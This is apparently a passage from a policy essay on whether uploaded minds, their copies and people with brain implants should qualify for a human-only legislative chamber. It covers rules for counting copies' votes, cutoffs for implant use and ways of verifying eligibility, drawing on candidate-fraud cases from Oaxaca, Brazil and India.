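An optimist can start from gradual uploading. If surgeons replaced 1% of a person's brain each month with circuits that did the same work, it seems the person could survive losing the first 1%, and if they survived every step, they would survive all hundred. It is then hard to see why faster replacement would kill them, and very fast replacement closely resembles destructive uploading. Chalmers does not claim to know which argument is right about the destructive case, but he would be willing to upload gradually.

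If a person uploads gradually, there is no obvious day on which to remove them from the electoral register. It would also be odd to admit people who uploaded over a hundred months while excluding those who did it in an afternoon, since both could end up as the same program.

It is even harder to decide whether copies qualify. Parfit imagined surgeons putting each half of a person's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with the same memories and character. Neither has a better claim than the other to be the original. Parfit concluded that the original is not the same person as either of them, but that this matters much less than we tend to think, because each of them has everything that makes survival worth wanting.

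David Lewis disagreed, arguing that two people had shared one body until the operation. This may be sound metaphysics, but an electoral register could not be run on it. If a citizen made 10,000 copies after an election, it would follow that 10,001 people had only one vote between them at that election.

### Why survival does not settle eligibility

Even if everyone agreed that an emulation was the same person as the citizen it was made from, it might not be eligible for a human seat, because people can lose a qualification without ceasing to exist. For example, Australia's constitution bars people with a second nationality from sitting in parliament, but someone who acquires one is still the same person. Likewise, someone could consistently believe that a citizen survived uploading but stopped being human in the process.

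Agreeing that the citizen had died wouldn't settle the matter either, because the emulation would then be a new person who might still deserve political rights. Bradley and Saad, for instance, think that Emma has a claim to a vote even though she isn't a continuation of anyone. The principles against discriminating by substrate or origin would also apply to a new person.

A legislature could enact that an emulation takes over the citizen's registration without waiting for philosophers to agree on whether the two are the same person, much as the law lets a company outlive its founders. If Parfit is right that several successors can in effect share one person's survival, the useful question is how to divide the citizen's legal position among them. Inheritance law offers a model for most of what a citizen owns, but a vote is harder to divide.

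### Four ways to count the votes of copies

A hypothetical country has 1,000,000 citizens, all of whom can vote. A hundred of them upload destructively, leaving 999,900 biological citizens, and each of the hundred emulations makes 10,000 copies of itself. There are now 1,000,100 emulations in 100 copy groups. The table shows how many votes the emulations would have under four rules. Under the last rule, each extra copy is assumed to count for a hundredth of a vote.

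| Rule | Votes held by copy groups | All votes | Copy groups' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per running instance | 1,000,100 | 2,000,000 | 50.005% |
| One inherited vote per copy group | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| The copier's vote, divided among the copies | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Votes discounted for similarity | 10,100 | 1,010,000 | 1% |

If every copy is a person, ordinary equal voting gives one vote to each running instance. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned against this rule for AI systems, and the example shows why. A hundred people, who made up one in ten thousand of the original electorate, now have 200 more votes with their copies than everyone else combined.

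One argument for counting each copy as a separate person is that copies diverge. Identical twins start out as near-duplicates, yet each gets a vote. Two copies who have spent ten years in different jobs might disagree about politics as much as any siblings. Bradley and Saad treat Emma's copies as distinct persons and argue that deleting one could seriously wrong it. It would be strange to protect copies from deletion because they are separate people but count them as one person when they vote.

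It is also unclear which instances would count. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma can hand parts of a problem to copies that last just long enough to solve them. A campaign could similarly rent hardware on the morning of an election, run copies that vote, and switch the hardware off when the polls close. People discussing uploads online have suggested making each copy wait before it can vote, as children do. This would stop copies made on election day from voting, but a sponsor willing to wait could make them earlier.

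The idea of inherited votes came from the same online discussions. Each citizen receives one vote, which an emulation of that citizen inherits. Any further copies have to share that vote, either by choosing one member to cast it or by deciding together. In the example, the copy groups then have 100 votes in total, the same number the hundred citizens had before they uploaded, no matter how many copies they make.

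A copy group still needs a rule for deciding how to cast its single vote. The obvious rule, an equal say for every copy, recreates the original problem within the group. Suppose two copies, Ana and Bea, disagree about a tax. Ana can make nine more copies of herself and outvote Bea ten to one. Bea's side would then have no share in the group's vote.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest another arrangement, in which someone who makes duplicates might have to share their voting power with them. If each holds a fraction of the vote, each can vote as it likes, and the group needs no internal election. A group that splits 60 to 40 over a candidate adds 0.6 of a vote to one side and 0.4 to the other, whereas an internal election by majority rule would give its whole vote to one side.

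If a group's vote is always divided equally among its members, Ana can still shrink Bea's share by copying herself. A better rule would give each new copy half the share of the member who made it. Bea would then keep her half of the vote however many copies Ana made. But an emulation that started with a full vote and made ten copies in a row would be left with 1/1,024 of a vote, while its first copy had half. The law could avoid this by letting the emulation make all ten copies at once and divide its share equally with them.

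A more serious objection is that dividing a vote 10,001 ways leaves each copy with almost no say. If the copies are full persons, this comes close to the disenfranchisement that Bradley and Saad object to. One answer is that every copy remembers choosing to be copied on these terms, whereas no human child chooses to be born. This answer is reasonable when the original chose freely, but it does not work for a mind like Emma, whose makers copied her without giving her a choice.

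After a non-destructive scan, the biological original belongs to the copy group too. If that person's emulation made 10,000 copies of itself and the whole group shared one vote equally, the biological citizen would have 1/10,002 of a vote. Someone who stole a politician's scan and ran it many times could take away nearly all of the politician's vote. The sharing rule should therefore apply only to copies that the original authorised. The law would have to deal separately with unauthorised copies, perhaps by giving them no votes and punishing whoever made them.

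The last rule, also proposed in online discussions of uploading, is to give less weight to the votes of similar minds. One way to measure similarity is to compress two minds into a single file. If that file is hardly bigger than a compressed file of one mind, the two count as hardly more than one voter. This rule handles divergence well, because two copies would gain voting power as they grew apart.

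A campaign could easily cheat this rule by fixing its copies' views on taxation and randomising everything it didn't care about, such as their favourite colours and tastes in music. The copies would look diverse but vote as a bloc. The rule also seems unfair to ordinary people who are alike. A close-knit religious community might lose votes because its members agreed with one another. The state would also need to examine everyone's mind to measure how alike they were.

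A discount of this kind also slows copying but still rewards it. If each extra copy is worth a hundredth of a vote, the hundred emulations have 1% of all votes, a hundred times their share as citizens. They could still win a majority by making just under a million copies each. Only inherited or divided votes remove that reward entirely, and dividing votes by halves also protects a copy that disagrees with its relatives. Halving therefore looks like the best of the four options, at least for copies of people who were already citizens.

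None of this helps with minds that aren't copies of any citizen, which a company could still mass-produce to win an election. Shulman and Bostrom mention that a society might control very fast reproduction by issuing a limited number of permits, or by requiring creators to put up enough money in advance to support the minds they create. Permits would limit the number of new voters directly, but the funding requirement might not stop a rich sponsor.

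### What inherited votes leave unsolved

If all copies of an emulated citizen shared that citizen's one vote, the ability to copy emulations would be a much weaker reason to exclude them from human seats. The copies would also need to share one right to stand for election, or a popular citizen could fill the whole chamber with copies. With both limits in place, a hundred uploaded citizens would have no more votes or candidates than they had before. The limits would work only if the state could find undeclared copies.

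An emulated member would still have some staffing advantages. Thousands of copies could read bills and answer letters while one of them sat in the chamber, and no biological member could hire staff who knew their mind so well. The legislature could limit these advantages by counting copies towards each member's staff allowance.

Emulations might also accumulate because they don't die of old age. Suppose each generation has a million people, one in ten uploads at the end of life, and no emulation ever stops running. After ten generations there would be a million emulated voters alongside a million biological ones, even if nobody had made extra copies. A legislature that created the chamber to stop humans from being outnumbered might want inherited votes to expire after, say, a hundred years.

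If the chamber exists to protect people with biological bodies, emulations remain ineligible regardless of how the law counts their votes. When a person survives being scanned, they should keep a full vote for the human seats and share with their emulations only their vote for the rest of the legislature. Otherwise a citizen could lose part of their representation as a human by being scanned.

The case is less clear if the purpose is to leave certain decisions to humans, because the answer depends on what makes a judgement human. One view is that an emulation's judgement is human because a human life formed it. Another is that a decision to go to war should belong to people who have no backup if the war kills them. Whoever writes the law would have to choose between these views.

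Emulations have the best chance of qualifying for a chamber created to honour a settlement. An uploaded citizen who belonged to the founding generation could keep one place in the settlement, which any copies would share. If founding citizens could upload and stay eligible, a cut-off date would no longer cause the chamber to run out of members. The founding generation might instead hold the seats forever, while humans born later could never stand.

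## Deciding when an augmented person still qualifies

A rule that requires a living human brain excludes every emulation. Under such a rule, it is unclear whether a citizen with a brain implant qualifies, and many people already have one.

### Brain implants in 2026

A brain-computer interface reads brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. By early December 2026, about 120 people in China had lived with an implanted one for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. Elon Musk's company Neuralink says it has more than 30 participants (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Its rival Synchron, which threads electrodes into a blood vessel instead of opening the skull, has implanted ten of its first-generation devices, but it stopped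 enrolling patients for the second generation in November because of a problem with the wire that joins the electrodes to the electronics (Huxiu, *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组*, 2026).

These three counts come to about 160 people, and the number has grown quickly. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a review that found only 67 people with implants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023.

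Most of these devices detect what the user is trying to do, and none of them reads the user's opinions. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) describes NEO, the first implant of this kind approved for commercial sale. Its electrodes rest on the brain's protective outer layer and pick up activity when a paralysed patient thinks about moving a hand, and a robotic glove then makes the movement. Other implants decode speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with the nerve disease ALS who talks through one with that accuracy and works full time.

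Some devices also stimulate the brain. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and other conditions, has helped more than 244,000 patients since 1997. Xing and colleagues describe five people who felt touch through stimulation of the cortex, one of them over ten years. In October, surgeons gave a third blind patient an implant that stimulates the visual cortex. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that the implant's makers compare the result to looking through the holes of a colander. Neuralink had not yet implanted its own vision device in a patient by 3 December, according to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026).

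A rule that excluded anyone with a device in the brain would therefore bar a great many people, nearly all of them patients.

### Four possible lines

A drafter could limit the share of the brain's work that devices do, or require that the person be able to function without them. The rule could instead exclude anyone whose device an outsider can alter, or anyone whose abilities far exceed the ordinary human range. The table applies these four rules to the two augmented citizens among the test cases and to a patient who speaks through a present-day implant.

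| Line | Implants do half the brain's work | Maker can alter the implant remotely | Patient speaks through an implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of brain function | Excluded if the limit is below half | Eligible if the device is small | Eligible |
| Function without the device | Excluded | Depends on what the device does | Excluded, unless only thinking counts |
| Outside alteration | Eligible if nobody else can alter the implants | Excluded | Excluded if the maker can change the software |
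| Ability beyond the human range | Eligible if the implants only replace lost function | Eligible unless the device enhances | Eligible |

The amount of hardware in a person's brain matters little for most of the purposes a human-only chamber might serve. A citizen whose brain is half implants still needs food and clean air, and still belongs to the generation that made the settlement. Copying is a partial exception because the hardware could be copied, but a copy of that half alone might not be a competent voter.

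### Replacing a brain 1% at a time

A limit on how much of a person's brain function can be artificial needs a unit of measurement. Counting neurons could mislead, because about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Doctors have found a few people who were born without a cerebellum and still lead fairly ordinary lives. A citizen with an artificial cerebellum would have hardware doing the work of about 80% of their neurons, but might vote exactly as before. A much smaller device in the circuits that govern fear or reward could change their politics.

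Suppose that scientists nevertheless agree on how to measure the share of a brain's function that has been replaced, and the rule allows up to 50%. Ines has a degenerative disease, which surgeons treat by replacing 1% of her brain's function a month, as in Chalmers's example of gradual uploading. She qualifies after fifty months but not after fifty-one, although she has the same memories and views as she did a month earlier.

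Moving the limit wouldn't help. Everyone agrees that a citizen with no implants qualifies. If replacing one more per cent of the brain never made a difference, a citizen at 1% would also qualify, then one at 2%, and so on up to someone whose brain was entirely hardware. That person is in effect an emulation with a body, so a chamber that excludes emulations has to set its limit somewhere between 0% and 100%. Wherever it sets the limit, the last person to qualify and the first to fail will differ by 1%. With steps of a hundredth of a per cent, nobody could tell the two apart.

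Deciding how much augmentation is too much is a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, because any cutoff will separate people who are nearly identical. Lawmakers already accept this problem in the voting age. Someone who turns 18 on election day can vote and someone born a day later can't, though political maturity doesn't arrive overnight. When the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, it replaced one arbitrary cutoff with another. Judging each teenager individually instead would be slow and easy for officials to abuse. So a cutoff for augmentation shouldn't be rejected just because it separates near-identical people.

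But a limit on implants would be harder to defend than a voting age. A 17-year-old can vote in a later election, whereas Ines would lose her eligibility for good. Officials can also check age on a birth certificate. And because Ines could put off her fifty-first operation, as nobody can put off a birthday, the rule would give her a reason to leave her disease untreated. If a legislature needs a limit to keep out fully artificial brains, it could set one that very few patients will reach, perhaps 90%, and let sitting members who exceed it finish their terms. The citizen whose implants do half the brain's work would then qualify.

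### Switching the device off

The second line seems to separate tools from parts of the mind. A member whose implant only sharpened their memory could give it up and still be a competent legislator, but the citizen with half a brain's worth of implants could not. For the citizen whose implant can be altered by its maker, the result depends only on what the device does.

A person may need a device to communicate but not to think. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht whose implant was her only way to start communicating for more than three years. If examiners had switched it off to see whether she could still reason, she would have had no way to show them. They might also have harmed her. Xing and colleagues treat interruption as a safety concern when a patient has no effective fallback.

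The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a case in 2004 that raises another difficulty. A Dutch man with Parkinson's disease became manic when his brain stimulator was on and ran up large debts. With it off he was lucid but bedridden. While lucid, he chose to have the stimulator on and live in a psychiatric hospital. If he had wanted a seat in a human-only chamber, he would have passed the test with the stimulator off but served with it on.

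The line can also admit people whose eligibility should be in doubt. Someone with a healthy brain could function well without their implant but still have it make all their political decisions in the chamber.

### Who can alter the implant

If the chamber exists to keep certain decisions human, who controls an implant matters more than how much of the brain's work it does. A citizen whose implants do half of that work still decides how to vote using their own memories and values, as long as nobody else can change the implants. A far smaller device could be more dangerous if its maker could adjust how much its user fears a war or trusts a particular colleague.

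Suppose a chamber of 100 members is about to reject a bill by 52 votes to 48, and several of the 52 have implants from one company. The company could pass the bill 51 to 49 by using the implants to change three of their votes, without persuading or bribing anyone. One software update could reach every member with the device, which gives the maker much the same power as a sponsor who can copy voters.

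A hidden change in brain stimulation differs from the ways outsiders already influence legislators, such as lobbying, pressure from party whips and prescribed antidepressants. A member can disagree with a lobbyist and knows when a whip is applying pressure. With a hidden change in stimulation, the member has no argument to reject, and the effect might feel exactly like changing one's mind. Antidepressants are a closer comparison, but the member agrees to take them and the doctor usually has no interest in the vote.

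Devices that only read the brain pose a milder version of the problem. Software that turns brain activity into speech has to choose between possible words, and the company that maintains it could bias those choices. A member would probably notice if "no" came out as "yes", but might not notice if their speeches became slightly friendlier to the company.

A complete ban on outside alteration would exclude many people whose implants need maintenance. Doctors adjust stimulators, and Xing and colleagues point out that a firmware update or a revised decoder changes the system a patient is exposed to. They propose recording when each version starts and stops, so that doctors can trace a later problem to the right version. A legislature could require the same record, forbid changes without the member's informed consent, and have an independent doctor approve them. The citizen with the alterable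 implant would then become eligible as soon as the maker gave up its access, without an operation.

These rules would not protect a member who consents to everything the maker suggests. Such a member resembles one who always obeys an outside AI adviser, and should be covered by rules about conduct rather than hardware.

### Enhancement and political equality

The fourth line concerns what a person can do. Current implants mostly give patients less ability than an ordinary body would, but companies aim to do more. Paradromics' first participant used her implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone, but the company describes its platform as designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities" (Paradromics, 2026).

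Human ability already varies widely without augmentation. An Indian student recited 70,000 digits of pi from memory in 2015, and no parliament would have excluded him for it. Few jobs set an upper limit on ability, but in 2000 a US appeals court let the police department of New London, Connecticut, reject an applicant who had scored too high on an intelligence test. The department's concern, that clever recruits would get bored and leave, is rarely raised about legislators.

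A better reason for an upper limit is that enhanced people might dominate everyone else. The philosopher Daniel Wikler considered this in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). Societies generally let adults run their own lives if they can manage ordinary tasks, such as signing a contract, and cleverer adults get no extra rights. But the number of people who can manage depends on how hard the tasks are. If most people were enhanced, they might redesign contracts, taxes and elections to suit themselves, and people of ordinary intelligence might no longer cope. The majority could then restrict those people's freedom for their own protection, as societies now do with some people who have intellectual disabilities. Anyone who accepts today's restrictions would find it awkward to object to the new ones.

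Allen Buchanan, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), thinks enhanced people would not have a higher moral status. He treats personhood as a threshold, so anyone who can respond to moral reasons and answer for their actions has full status, and being better at either does not raise it. He still takes Wikler's worry seriously, because equal status does not guarantee equal rights.

Nicholas Agar's *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?* (2013) is less reassuring. He notes that a person has a higher moral status than a mouse, and a mouse than a stone, and he sees no good reason to assume that the series stops with us. Beings above us might be entitled to sacrifice our interests in an emergency, much as scientists sacrifice animals in medical experiments. Agar concludes that we should avoid creating such beings. Buchanan can reply that nobody has described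 what the higher status would consist in. Agar's answer, that a mouse could not describe ours either, is clever but makes his claim almost impossible to test.

None of these arguments shows that an enhanced person stops being human. Wikler's gives the best reason to guarantee a political voice to people without enhancements, because a well-meaning majority might take away their rights. A human-only chamber would not give them that voice if enhanced candidates won every seat. The legislature could respond by reserving some seats for unenhanced people or by limiting particular advantages. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rights such as free speech would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws restrict billionaires' speech. Similar limits could apply to a member who could draft ten thousand amendments overnight.

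The two augmented citizens would pass this test as long as their devices only did what healthy tissue does. The test therefore doesn't address the maker's ability to alter an implant.

### Whether an implant differs from a tablet

All of these lines treat a device in the skull differently from one on a desk. Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenge that distinction in *The Extended Mind* (1998).

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers describe a person who must judge whether a shape on a screen will fit into a socket. In the first version, the person rotates the shape in their imagination. In the second, they press a button that makes the computer rotate it. In the third, set in the future, a brain implant rotates it as fast as the computer did. Most people would say that the implant is part of the person's thinking, but the computer did the same operation for the same purpose. Clark and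 Chalmers argue that if the only difference is whether the operation happens inside or outside the skull, that is not a good enough reason to count one as thinking and the other as only using a tool.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example applies this to memory. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes there too. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. Their conclusion depends on how Otto uses the notebook. He always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and he wrote the information there because he had already accepted it. They are unsure whether this last condition is necessary.

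Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that Otto's notebook can affect his thinking without being part of it, a distinction they say Clark and Chalmers miss. They add that thoughts are about things in their own right, whereas ink marks mean something only by convention. Robert Rupert points out that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack. For example, people remember words better if they came up with them themselves. Clark replies that a Martian's memory might lack these quirks too and still be memory.

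Another objection is that the argument would make too many things part of the mind. If Otto's notebook qualifies, perhaps a phone full of saved messages does too, or a spouse who remembers birthdays for both partners. The conditions about trust and constant access are meant to exclude such cases, but many people's phones now meet them.

A limit on the share of thinking that hardware performs would have to count tablets and phones if Clark and Chalmers are right, and might exclude half the legislature. The limit would also be hard to apply on Adams and Aizawa's view, because they don't count an implant as part of the mind merely because it is inside the head. It would have to work in the right way, and examiners would need a theory of what that is. On either view, examiners couldn't use the skull alone as the boundary of the mind.

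The skull can still be a sensible boundary for a law. A legislature can ask members to leave their tablets outside for a vote, but it can't ask them to remove half their brain. Opening someone's head to inspect a device is also much more intrusive than opening a laptop. And the maker of a brain-stimulating implant could directly change how its user feels, while a tablet's maker could do so only by showing the user something. These are reasons to regulate implants and tablets differently, regardless of which is part of the mind.

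### Why a hardware rule would exclude patients first

The people in the 2026 trials are paralysed, blind or losing their speech. A rule against brain hardware would therefore exclude disabled people long before it excluded people who get implants to improve their memory. The man with ALS who works full time through his implant could lose the right to stand for a human seat because he uses it to speak.

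Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to protect disabled people's right to stand for election and hold office, "facilitating the use of assistive and new technologies where appropriate". The convention defines discrimination to include distinctions that have the effect of denying disabled people equal rights, whatever their purpose, so the hardware rule could count as discrimination even if it excludes people for their devices and not for their disabilities. Patients could still stand for the legislature's other seats, but those are open to digital minds, and a human citizen might reasonably resent having to compete only there.

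Testing each patient's mental abilities would not clearly solve the problem. In 2013 the UN committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities found that Hungary had violated Article 29 by denying the vote to six people under guardianship. It also found that even an individual assessment of someone's capacity to vote would be discriminatory. The European Court of Human Rights has been more permissive, and in 2021 it upheld Denmark's exclusion of some people under guardianship from voting. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, so for a US legislature the objection would be mainly moral.

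A drafter might exempt medical devices and disqualify people only for enhancements. This would protect today's patients, but the categories may not stay separate. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient whose implant both stimulates his brain to help him recover movement and lets him control a computer by thought. A future memory implant for dementia might leave a 75-year-old with a better memory than they had at 30, and it would be cruel to make them refuse the treatment to qualify for the chamber.

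A rule about control treats patients better, because it leaves them eligible however much hardware they need. It still burdens them more than other members, because their devices need repairs and adjustment, and getting an independent doctor's approval takes time and money. The legislature should pay for this and allow urgent repairs at any hour. Otherwise a member whose speech implant failed on the morning of a vote might be unable to speak in the debate while waiting for permission to have it fixed.

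## Verifying eligibility and preventing false claims

An electoral officer applying a human-only rule needs facts about a claimant's body and past, which the claimant may have good reasons to hide. At least seven tests could provide some of these facts.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open | Cost in privacy | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The claimant will state on the record that they qualify | Whether the statement is true | Very low | Electoral office |
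| Birth and citizenship records | A certain child was born on a certain date and became a citizen | Whether the claimant is that child, and what has happened to their brain since | Low, as the state already has the records | Civil registry |
| Medical or genetic examination | The body is human, and how much of the brain is living tissue | Who controls the claimant's decisions | High, and genetic results also expose relatives | Public hospital |
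| Device inspection | What an implant does and who has access to it that day | What the next update will do | High, as device logs may contain brain recordings | Independent engineers and a doctor |
| Attendance in person | A body is in the room | Whether the mind directing it is there too | Low | Electoral office or the chamber's staff |
| Recognition by other members of the group | People who know the claimant accept them | Anything the witnesses can't see or won't admit | Moderate, as neighbours discuss the claimant's life | Local panel or assembly |
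| Personhood credential | An issuer once accepted the holder as a human with no earlier credential from it | Who is using the credential now | Low in use, but sometimes high at enrolment | Government or private issuer |

A signed self-declaration gives prosecutors evidence they can use if it turns out to be false, and it places almost no burden on honest claimants, even though self-declaration looks too weak to count as a test.

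Checking public records is nearly as cheap, but a genuine record doesn't prove that whoever presents it is the person it names. An emulation of a dead citizen could present that citizen's birth certificate, and the officer would still have to decide whether the emulation was the same person as the child named on it.

A medical examination comes closest to testing for a biological body. A DNA test can't show whether a candidate thinks with a biological brain, so a doctor would have to image the brain. The scan might also reveal a tumour or early dementia, which few candidates would want to disclose to an electoral office. Some implants make MRI scans dangerous, so doctors would need another method for many of the candidates whose status is in doubt.

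Engineers inspecting an implant would check who can change its software and whether the installed version matches the one its maker declared. But software can behave differently during an inspection. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software reduced emissions properly only during official tests.

Requiring claimants to appear in person excludes any who exist only on a server, until someone builds a robot that can pass for human face to face. Asking neighbours or relatives to identify a claimant helps to match the person to their records, but people who have moved often or fallen out with their families may struggle to find someone who can do this.

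### Personhood credentials

The newest of the seven tests is a response to AI systems that pose as people online. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a digital credential in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a person without revealing which person. An issuer, such as a tax authority, first checks that the applicant is human and has not already received a credential from it. When a website later requests proof, the holder's device supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows the website only that the visitor has a valid credential and, if the website needs this, that nobody has used that credential there before. Neither the issuer nor other websites can trace the visit.

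In 2024, AI systems could neither pass as a person offline nor forge modern cryptography, and the scheme depends on both limits. Lifelike robots would undermine the first, and a fast solution to the mathematical problems behind the credentials would undermine the second. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, and they take no position on whether future AI systems should count as persons in morality or law. They don't discuss how an issuer should treat an uploaded citizen, so a legislature would have to decide that before it could rely on the credential.

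Anonymity is of little use to candidates running under their own names. The credentials would suit voters better, for instance if only humans could elect the members and the state wanted to confirm that voters were human without recording who voted. The proposal would still need changing, because it allows each person one credential from each issuer, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that none becomes too powerful. A citizen with credentials from five issuers could vote five times unless the state accepted only one issuer or the issuers compared their lists. Either change would bring back some of the danger to privacy and civil liberties that the design was meant to avoid.

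Holders can also transfer their credentials. Adler and colleagues worry about "authentication farms", where people would verify accounts and pass them to AI systems. They suggest expiry dates and regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. These measures can't stop a holder from keeping the credential and doing whatever an AI recommends.

By November 2026 personhood credentials were still, in the words of *Clear Human Web* (2026), "a concept and a framework without a deployment". It contrasts them with systems already in use that recognise a unique human by the iris and leave enrolment to one private operator. In World ID, one such system, a device called the Orb captures the iris, and the system then checks privately that the person has not enrolled before (*BioBind*, 2026). Later face checks take place on the user's phone, but a draft design would move some of them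 to a sealed part of a cloud server, which would process the raw images. An iris scan would help to stop one person from registering twice, but it would not reveal that a citizen's brain is mostly hardware, since their eyes would be the same as before.

### Oaxaca: false declarations and a paper trail

Mexican parties must nominate equal numbers of men and women. In December 2017, the southern state of Oaxaca decided that transgender and muxe candidates would count towards the gender they declared. Muxes come from one region of Oaxaca, are considered male at birth and grow up with feminine identities. IEEPCO, the state's electoral institute, says that no earlier Mexican rule had explicitly recognised trans people's political participation.

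The following April, the institute told parties to correct lists that broke the rules, including the rules on gender balance. Some parties responded by refiling male candidates as women. Trans groups complained that the parties were usurping their identity, and the institute cancelled the registrations of 17 people, who were either candidates to lead town councils or their stand-ins. Ten days before the July election, Mexico's federal electoral court, the Tribunal Electoral del Poder Judicial de la Federación, ruled in *SUP-JDC-304/2018 y acumulados* (2018). It upheld 15 of the cancellations, though on different grounds, and restored the other two registrations.

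The judges held that a declaration of gender is normally sufficient and that officials should presume good faith. They refused to require amended birth certificates, because most Mexican states had no procedure for issuing them, and they called medical and genetic proof discriminatory, costly and inaccessible. But they held that officials must investigate when there is clear evidence that someone declared a gender to gain an improper advantage. The 15 had described themselves as men on their first forms and as women only after the institute objected to the lists. The other two had declared themselves women from the start, and nothing in their files contradicted them. In at least one case the judges suspected forgery and referred the papers to the national electoral institute.

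One judge, Reyes Rodríguez Mondragón, would have cancelled all 17. He wanted parties to provide some minimal, objective evidence of gender identity for any candidate filling a place meant for a woman. But he agreed with his colleagues that the state institute should not have used a disciplinary procedure. He thought refusing the registration would be enough, since punishing people over the gender they declare could deter genuine trans candidates.

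A human-only chamber could copy the presumption of good faith and the distinction between refusing a candidate and punishing one. An augmented citizen who wrongly believes they qualify should only lose the candidacy, while someone who forges a medical report should face prosecution. The method that caught the 15 would also catch an emulation that had been registered as a digital citizen for years and declared itself human when a seat became vacant. It would miss anyone who had filed consistent papers from the start.

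The tactic continued after the ruling. In 2021, the party Fuerza por México re-registered four male candidates as women in the state of Tlaxcala, according to VICE's *Men Are Pretending to Be Trans in Mexico*. Catholic News Agency cites a Mexican journalist who put the number at 18. The party's state president denied that the candidates were fake and said he couldn't pry into people's privacy.

Oaxaca has since rewritten its rules twice. IEEPCO's *Lineamientos en materia de paridad de género* (2021) tied trans and muxe candidacies to two articles of the state's civil code and required the institute to publish a list of these candidates. Publishing the list lets people who know a candidate object, but it also exposes candidates who may have told few people that they are trans.

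IEEPCO's *Lineamientos en materia de paridad entre mujeres y hombres y acciones afirmativas* (2024) requires different evidence for different groups. Parties must document at least three links between an Indigenous candidate and the community, from a list of ten that includes speaking the language and having held a traditional office. The community's general assembly is first in the order of bodies that can certify these links. A disabled candidate needs a certificate from a public health institution, while candidates for places reserved for sexual and gender diversity need only declare that they belong to that group. This is a sensible model for human seats, because a birth record, a device log and a doctor's report are evidence of different facts, and few claimants should have to provide all three.

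### Brazil: changed declarations are weak evidence of fraud

Brazilian candidates have been able to declare their race since at least 2014. TSE, Brazil's electoral court, says the answers did not then affect campaign money or broadcasting time. Parties later had to give Black candidates a share of public campaign funds equal to their share of the party's candidates. "Black" covered people who call themselves black (*preto*) or brown (*pardo*). O Popular found 31 candidates in the state of Goiás who had called themselves white in 2018 and then registered as brown or black.

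National figures make it harder to assume that such changes are fraudulent. In 2020, when the funding rule first applied, at least 21,000 candidates gave a different race from the one they had declared in 2016, Jornal do Tocantins reported. About 36% of them (roughly 7,600 people) changed from white to brown, a group whose candidates brought their parties money, but 30% (roughly 6,300) changed from brown to white and so can't have been after the funds. Some of those who changed to brown probably were after the funds, but specialists also pointed to a growing number of Brazilians who see themselves as black or brown after campaigns against racism.

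Universities and public employers in Brazil use panels that look at applicants to check the race they declare for quotas. A coordinator of such panels at the University of São Paulo told Brasil de Fato that self-declaration would ideally be enough, but many white people had cheated. Each panel sets its own criteria, which are hard to define because the quotas cover brown as well as black applicants. His university's panels judge physical appearance, though some applicants think ancestry should count. In another Brasil de Fato article, a critic of candidates who had changed their declarations warned against the "my grandfather was Black" trap. Judging by appearance makes sense if the quotas are meant to counter discrimination, since people discriminate by what they see.

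Appearance would be a poor guide to eligibility for a human-only chamber, because implants are invisible and a robot might one day look human. The Brazilian figures are more useful as a warning about records. Many citizens will honestly change their status as they receive implants or have them removed, so an officer should ask why an entry changed rather than treat the change as proof of fraud. A party that received extra money for each human candidate would also have a reason to nominate candidates whose eligibility was doubtful, even in seats it expected to lose.

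Brazil made it compulsory for candidates in the 2024 local elections to declare their race, and let Indigenous candidates name their people. Of the 2,479 Indigenous candidates, 1,966 named one, according to O Jacaré (2024). A study by the research group Inesc, quoted in the same article, suggests that naming a people could help contain fraud because it connects a candidate to a territory and a community. Members of that people can say if they have never heard of the candidate. Humanity is far too large for such a check, so someone claiming to be human would need to name a town, a school or a family.

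### India: certificates and years of litigation

India reserves parliamentary seats for the Scheduled Castes, groups that others long treated as untouchable. Candidates for these seats need a certificate of their caste, and in the state of Maharashtra a scrutiny committee can check whether it is valid. In 1994, the Supreme Court told states to create such committees after people used false certificates to get college places.

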